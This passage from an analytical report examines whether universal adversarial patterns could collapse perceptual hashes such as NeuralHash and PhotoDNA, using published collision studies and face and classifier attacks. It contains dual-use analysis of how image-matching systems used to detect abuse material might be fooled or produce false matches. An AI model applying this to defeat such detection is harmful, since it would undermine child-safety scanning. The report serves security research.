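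| Lv and colleagues, eight face hashes | 64 bits | each person's own centre and the centres of random groups | 83–95% | 4–7% |

Both face attacks allowed changes of up to 16 out of 255. When Tang and colleagues tested the pattern on networks they had not used to compute it, scores for 64-bit codes ranged from 12% to 62%, so the effect depended largely on the particular hash.

Some of the scores may be a sign of collapse. Lv and colleagues also tested a version of AdvHash, the visible patch described in the previous section, by adding one patch to photographs of everyone. On one network, the score fell to 3.57% and stayed there after JPEG compression and after added noise. The test used 50 photographs of each of 28 people. If every altered photograph returned pictures of the same person, the results would be correct for that person's 50 photographs and wrong for all the others, giving a score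 of 1/28, or 3.57% (own arithmetic). The team's own faint pattern had a similar score, 3.61%, on another network.

This is only a hint, because the average score would be about the same if each altered photograph returned pictures of a randomly chosen person, though three identical results would then be something of a coincidence. The photographs could also return the same person without having identical codes. If the centres for different people are 32 bits apart, a code that differs from one centre in up to 15 bits is still closest to that centre. Two altered photographs could therefore return the same person even if their codes differed in 30 of 64 bits (own arithmetic), which is almost as far apart as two random codes typically are.

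Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025) continued this work on face retrieval in *Toward a Universal, Transferable, and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Framework*. Face hashes are an easier target than NeuralHash, so these results make a collapse more plausible but don't show that it would happen to a hash designed for finding copies.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have added one faint pattern to a large set of unseen photographs and counted how many received the same perceptual hash. Hooda and colleagues' failed attempt used a physical object. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer gave many pictures the same hash, but used a different perturbation for each picture. McKeown and Buchanan added the same thick black border to every photograph, but had not optimised it to make the hashes match.

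A convincing test would use a hash whose weights were fixed beforehand and tens of thousands of unrelated photographs not used to compute the pattern. The main result would be the collapse rate, and researchers would also need to report that rate for the unaltered photographs and for random patterns of the same size. For systems that accept near-matches, they would need to report the share of photographs whose hashes fall within the accepted distance of a single code.

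Even if no two codes matched exactly, the average distance between pairs of codes could reveal a partial collapse. In the common-shift model, shifting every score by half a standard deviation lowers that average from 48 bits to 41 (own arithmetic), long before exact matches become common. Repeating the measurement at several budgets above 10 would show how quickly the codes converge as the budget approaches 255, where complete collapse is certain.

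Two further measurements would help explain the result. Comparing the most common code with the hash of the pattern alone would test whether the pattern outweighs the images. Recording the scores before the hash reduces them to bits would show whether the pattern moves all the images by the same amount or also shrinks the differences between them.

Tang and colleagues have already computed the codes of more than 11,000 altered photographs for their plot. They would only have to count how many of those codes are identical to get a first answer for face hashes.

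## How would clusters of similar or similarly weak images change the answer?

The hash calculations so far have mostly treated photographs as a single group. Real collections contain many portraits, product shots and landscapes, and each kind may behave differently. Images of one kind may lie close together in the embedding or hash space before anyone alters them (clustered images). Separately, they may be unusually vulnerable to a given pattern (clustered vulnerability).

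Either can occur without the other. In this invented example, a single score decides one bit, which is 1 when the score is positive.

| Two pictures | Scores before | Change from the pattern | Scores after | Bits before | Bits after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close together | 0.2 and 0.3 | −1 and +1 | −0.8 and 1.3 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Far apart | 2 and −1 | −3 and −3 | −1 and −4 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

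The two similar pictures get different bits because the pattern affects them in opposite ways, while the two dissimilar pictures get the same bit because it affects them alike.

### The 96-bit calculation for a tighter group

In the common-shift model, moving every score by one standard deviation gave only 6 in 100 million images the chosen code. If a group of images has scores centred on the thresholds but spread only half as widely, the same shift equals two of the group's own standard deviations. It therefore gives about 11% of the group the chosen code, the same share that a shift of two standard deviations gave in the whole collection (own arithmetic).

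The scores show how tight this group is, but the codes do not. Each score is still equally likely to fall on either side of its threshold, so two codes from the group differ in about 48 bits, as any two codes do.

Most groups would not be centred on the thresholds, however. Suppose that every group has half the spread of the whole collection, and that differences between the groups' centres account for the rest. The success of a shift of one then depends on which code the attacker wants:

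- If it is the group's own most common code, about 70% of a typical group receives it.
- If it is an unrelated code, such as one on a scanner's list, about 1 in 6 trillion images of a typical group receive it.

The average success rate over all groups for the unrelated code is still 6 in 100 million (own arithmetic, assuming independent bits), because a few groups happen to lie near that code. Clustering therefore concentrates the successes in a few groups without raising the overall success rate of a common shift towards a fixed code. This concentration helps an attacker who can choose the code or the pictures.

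### What an average can hide

For any one code, the share of all images that receive it is a weighted sum over the groups:

overall rate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Here w is a group's share of the collection, and c is the share of that group's images that receive the code. If the tight group above makes up 1% of a collection of otherwise ordinary images, a shift of one gives an overall rate of 0.11%, and more than 99.99% of the successes come from the tight group (own arithmetic).

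A random sample can miss a smaller group. Suppose a pattern gives 90% of the images in one group the same code, but only one image in 10,000 belongs to that group. The overall success rate is then 0.009%, and a test on 1,000 random images has a 91% chance of finding no successes (own arithmetic). Researchers would have to report results by group to notice the effect. They would also have to define the groups before testing the pattern, because a search through thousands of small groups will find some that look weak by chance.

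The overall collapse rate can also be low even when every group of images collapses. If a collection has ten equal groups and each collapses completely onto its own code, the overall rate is only 10%. Classifiers partly resemble this case when a perturbation pushes images toward several dominant labels.

### Face photographs and NeuralHash

The best evidence of natural clustering in a deployed hash comes from *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel of KU Leuven (USENIX Security 2026). They computed the NeuralHash codes of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and as many pictures without people, none of them altered to cause collisions. They repeated the test on the face photographs at different levels of blur, since people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide who is in them.

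The faces produced 12 collisions between different-looking pictures, the first after about 2¹⁶ hashes, while the pictures without people produced none. If both kinds of picture were equally likely to collide, the chance of all 12 being among the faces would be 1 in 4,096 (own arithmetic). The researchers judged by eye whether two pictures looked different and did not count doubtful pairs.

| Pictures | Bits that are 1 in under 35% or over 65% of codes | Pairs of bits that agree under 40% or over 60% of the time | Collisions | First collision after | Collisions, newer NeuralHash |
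| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No people | 0 of 96 | 0.2% | 0 | none found | 0 |
| Faces | 30 | 14% | 12 | 70,000 hashes | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 39 | 23% | 12 | 38,000 | 50 |
| Faces, only the face blurred | 49 | 30% | 6 | 70,000 | 90 |
| Faces, medium blur | 51 | 39% | 126 | 6,200 | over 500 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 61 | 48% | 270 | 3,100 | over 1,000 |

The first two columns come from samples of 30,000 pictures, and an ideal hash would score close to zero on both. Faces score much higher, and blurring raises both scores. But uneven and dependent bits don't predict the number of collisions exactly. Blurring only the face made the bits less even and more dependent, yet it produced 6 collisions instead of 12. Numbers this small could differ by chance.

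The last column is for the updated version of NeuralHash on Macs. It did no better on sharp photographs and much worse on blurred ones.

Apple reproduced all the results and told the researchers that it was investigating solutions. The main limitation is the photographs, which are mostly frontal portraits of celebrities, more than 70% of them white. The researchers had no access to real abuse images.

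### How many bits do faces really use?

One way to summarise the result is by the length of an ideal hash that would collide as often. If a hash has n independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, two random images collide with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. The 202,599 faces form 20.5 billion pairs, of which 12 collided, or one in 1.7 billion. That rate corresponds to about 31 bits, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel get 30.7. With only 12 collisions, anything from 30 to 32 bits would be plausible (own arithmetic). For heavily blurred faces, they estimate 26.0 bits.

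Most of the loss seems to come from dependence between bits. The researchers calculated that if the bits were as uneven as measured but independent, the first collision among sharp faces would take about 2⁴³·⁵ hashes, roughly the same as for an ideal 86-bit hash. Uneven bits therefore explain the drop from 96 to 86 bits, but the drop from 86 to 31 needs another explanation (own arithmetic).

The unevenness also roughly shows how tight the face group is. On 66 of the 96 bits, the share of ones is between 35% and 65%, so the group's centre is within 0.39 of the group's own standard deviation from the threshold. If groups' centres vary as in the calculation above, the spread of faces on a typical score is about nine-tenths of the whole collection's spread, not half (own arithmetic). Faces apparently vary almost as much as other pictures on any single score, but their scores vary together.

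Correlated bits would help an attacker, because a pattern would have fewer separate conditions to satisfy. If we replace 96 bits with 31 in the common-shift model, 0.5% of faces get the chosen code with a shift of one, and 49% get it with a shift of two (own arithmetic). These percentages are probably too high, because the number 31 comes from the rare pairs that collide, and a few very similar photographs can produce most of those pairs.

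If all 12 collisions came from 1% of the faces, pairs within that 1% would collide about once in 170,000, as with a 17-bit hash, and the hash could be nearly ideal for the other 99%. The paper's estimate that about 5.5% of faces in a collection of 100 million would share a code with a different-looking face assumes that every face is equally likely to collide. In the hypothetical split, only about 1% of all faces would share a code, but they would include nearly every face in the vulnerable group (own arithmetic).

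Natural collisions are also far from collapse. Among the heavily blurred faces, the largest sets of different-looking pictures sharing a code contained five pictures, or 0.002% of the collection (own arithmetic). About two thirds of the near-identical pairs of sharp photographs got different codes. If small differences between copies of a photograph can flip a bit, a pattern that pushes a whole group to one exact code must leave every score well away from its threshold.

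### The two ImageNet collisions of 2021

*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* claims to be the first work to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, meaning collisions between images that nobody altered to make them collide. Its abstract on the conference's page omits "natural" and claims the first exact collisions of any kind. Both claims are wrong, because the artificial collisions of August 2021 came years earlier and natural ones followed them almost immediately.

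In a post for Roboflow (2021), Brad Dwyer reported searching 1.43 million ImageNet pictures for matching codes. Excluding identical files, he found 595 collisions. Nearly all were between versions of the same picture, such as crops or copies with a different watermark. The two exceptions were a nail that matched a ski and a hatchet that matched a nematode, a kind of worm. The 2026 paper doesn't cite this post. Its new contributions are the much higher collision rate for faces and the tests of PhotoDNA.

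Dwyer's two collisions came from about 1.02 trillion pairs, not the 2 trillion he gives, because squaring the number of pictures counts every pair twice. The rate is therefore one in 510 billion pairs, or about 39 bits, with a plausible range of 37 to 42 bits because there were only two collisions. Two faces were about 300 times as likely to collide as two ImageNet pictures. At the ImageNet rate, a set of 202,599 pictures would produce 0.04 collisions on average, so it is unsurprising that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found none among their pictures without people (own arithmetic).

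Even 39 bits is well below the 69 that McKeown and Buchanan's distances suggested for ordinary photographs. Dwyer points out that the pictures in both of his pairs have plain backgrounds. A small group of plain pictures could explain the gap, since it could produce almost all the collisions while hardly affecting the average distance between codes.

### PhotoDNA

Face photographs also produce false matches under PhotoDNA, so the problem isn't limited to hashes that use neural networks. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA at thresholds of 150 and 175, the two ends of the recommended range.

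| Hash and matching rule | False matches among 202,599 faces | First false match after | Equivalent ideal hash | Near-identical pairs missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralHash, exact match | 12 | 70,000 hashes | 30.7 bits | about 66% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 150 | 1 | 131,000 | 34.2 bits | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, distance up to 175 | 32 | 25,000 | 29.2 bits | 18% |

At the stricter threshold, PhotoDNA made fewer mistakes of both kinds than NeuralHash. But its 1,152-bit code separated different faces only about as well as an ideal 34-bit code. The closest false match had a distance of 144, although earlier work had reported no false matches below 200.

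A longer code therefore doesn't necessarily separate similar images. Near-matches explain part of the low figure, and the rest presumably comes from what faces have in common.

### Patterns made for one class

These collisions are evidence of clustered images. The evidence for clustered vulnerability comes mostly from classifiers, where researchers have computed a separate universal pattern for each class.

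In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Gupta, Sinha and colleagues computed a pattern for each label without a search or any training images. They removed the nonlinear steps from a trained network, so that each label's score became a weighted sum of the pixel values. The pattern for "violin" changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction lowers the violin score relative to the average of the other scores.

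With changes of up to 10 out of 255, these patterns fooled VGG-16 on 46% of images on average. The fooling rate varied widely between classes. It was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37. Mostly the same classes were weak on ResNet-18, where a class's rate differed from its VGG-16 rate by only 11 percentage points on average.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that some classes are inherently harder to attack in this way. But their method relies on a crude simplification of the network, so a class could seem hard to attack because the simplification represents it poorly. When they computed a separate perturbation for each image on the real network, again aiming to lower one score relative to the average of the others, they fooled VGG-16 on 96% of images.

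Computing a separate pattern for each class removes most of the differences between classes, at least on a small data set. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first added one universal pattern to images from all ten classes of CIFAR-10. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%, but pictures of birds kept their labels. With one pattern per class, accuracy fell to around 10% or below in every class, including birds.

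The bird pictures may have kept their correct label because the single pattern pushed all the other images towards "bird". Benz and colleagues expected uneven results because universal patterns contain features of some dominant class. If the model labelled every image "bird", the bird pictures would still be correct and overall accuracy would be 10%, which isn't far from 20.9%. A class that looks resistant because of its low fooling rate may therefore be the one that the pattern pushes other images towards.

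A pattern made for one group of images can also work on others. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed a pattern from five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. It cut accuracy by 63.2 points on those five classes, but also by 53.7 points on the other 95. When the team added a second loss term that penalised changes in the model's output for the other classes, accuracy fell by 48.8 points on the five and 17.3 on the rest. A pattern's effect on one group is therefore poor evidence that the weakness is specific to that group, unless researchers also test the pattern on other groups.

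The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the Double Targeted Attack, which looks for one pattern that pushes images of a single class towards a chosen label. Among the classifier attacks, this is the closest to pushing one group of images to a chosen output. The other patterns in this section only have to stop the model from giving the correct label.

### Patterns made for one person

A face-recognition network gives photographs of one person similar embeddings, so they form a cluster. Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, computed one pattern per person to stop such networks from recognising that person. They used at most ten photographs of each of 500 people and changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. They tested each pattern on other photographs of the same person, using six networks that they hadn't used to compute it.

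They also computed one pattern for everybody with the same basic method, so the results can be compared fairly directly. The figures below, averaged over all the networks (own arithmetic), show how often the closest match was a different person.

| Photographs | One pattern per person | One pattern for everybody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 ordinary people | 69% | 47% |
| 500 celebrities | 51% | 48% |

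Making a separate pattern for each person helped a lot for ordinary people but hardly at all for celebrities. The pattern for everybody had the advantage of being made from many more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. The patterns for individuals also tended to fail when a new photograph differed clearly in pose or lighting from those used to make the pattern, or when something covered part of the face.

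Another of their tests comes closer to collapse. With an improved version of the method, the closest match for 75% of altered photographs was somebody else when the database held unaltered photographs. This fell to 16% when the person's photograph in the database carried the same pattern (both figures are averages calculated for this report). The pattern had therefore moved the person's photographs away from their old position but kept most of them close together.

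This is consistent with the pattern shifting the outputs by the same amount, which preserves the differences within a group. It would also be consistent with the pattern affecting the output more than the faces do, because two photographs with the same pattern would then match regardless of who was in them. Adding the pattern to the database photographs of other people, which apparently didn't have it, would help distinguish between these explanations.

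### From a cluster to a shared direction

Images can be close together and still respond to a pattern in opposite ways, as in the first example above, so the face collisions don't show that one pattern would move all faces in the same direction.

Similar images don't always share the same weaknesses, as an experiment by Gupta and colleagues on handwritten digits shows. They computed single-image perturbations for many digits and found the five directions that these had most in common. Random patterns built from those directions fooled an ordinary network on 36% of other digits. After adversarial training, the figure was 1.7%. The digits were just as similar to one another in both cases, but their perturbations no longer had much in common. The trained network was also harder to fool in general, which would lower the second figure anyway but doesn't explain why the perturbations pointed in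 more varied directions than before.

*Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020) tested whether one pattern could make several photographs of the same person pass for someone else. As more photographs had to share the pattern, the success rate fell and the pattern became more visible. Part of this is unavoidable, because success required every photograph to fool the network. Still, the decline would not occur if all photographs of one person responded in the same way.

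To show that a group of images shares a weakness in a hash, researchers would have to measure the responses directly. They could record how each of the 96 scores changes for every image in the group and check whether the changes agree more than in a random group of the same size. They could then compute a pattern from half the group and test it on the other half. If this pattern worked much better on that half than one computed from the same number of random images, and better than it worked on other groups, the weakness would be specific to the group. Nobody seems to have published this test for NeuralHash or PhotoDNA.

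### When groups need different patterns

Even if every group had its own effective pattern, one pattern might not work on all of them. Suppose two groups each need a pattern at the full budget, and each pattern has no effect on the other group. If the patterns are perpendicular, combining them within the same Euclidean length leaves each at 71% of its strength. For the tight group in the calculation above, this would lower the share that receives the chosen code from 11% to 0.04% (own arithmetic). If the groups need opposite patterns, the patterns cancel when combined and affect neither group.

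Exact codes make this conflict worse. A pattern at 71% of its strength may still change most of a classifier's labels, but matching an exact code requires all 96 scores to be right, so the effects of a small loss of strength on each score multiply.

*CD-UAP* reports a similar result for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues attacked broad categories of CIFAR-100, such as fish or flowers, while trying not to affect the rest. VGG-19's accuracy fell by 33 points more inside the targeted category than outside it when they attacked one category at a time, and by 24 points more when they attacked two. Both figures are averages calculated for this report. Some categories were also much weaker than others. Accuracy fell by 71 points for large outdoor scenes but by only 34 for flowers, so belonging to a recognisable category doesn't make images equally easy to attack.

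An attacker could avoid the conflict by using a separate pattern for each group. Benz and colleagues point out that this normally fails as an attack on a classifier, because the attacker doesn't know the correct class of an incoming picture. People who alter their own photographs do know what is in them, so they could choose the matching pattern. But none of these patterns would be universal, since each is made for one kind of picture.

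### Finding and repairing a weak group

A weakness concentrated in one group of images can be easier to repair than one spread evenly over all images, if the group is known. Benz and colleagues trained networks against one pattern per class instead of a single pattern. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy under a universal attack rose from 88.5% to 93.0%, with large gains for the weakest classes, which were birds, cats, deer and dogs. On ten ImageNet classes, a larger network's accuracy under attack rose from 81.3% to 90.4%, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 89.0% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer images in each, the ResNet-18 gained only 1.4 points.

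This method needs labelled groups. Faces are easy to label, so a hash's designers could test them separately and train the network to tell one face from another better. The plain backgrounds in Dwyer's collisions are a less obvious group, which he noticed only after finding the collisions.

Simpler repairs would probably achieve less. Moving each threshold to the middle of the scores for faces would make the bits even for faces but less even for other pictures. It would also leave the bits dependent, and dependence seems to cause most of the loss of bits. Lowering PhotoDNA's distance threshold from 175 to 150 cut the false matches among faces from 32 to 1 but raised the share of missed copies from 18% to 24%. A stricter threshold would not remove NeuralHash's 12 collisions, because they were already exact matches.
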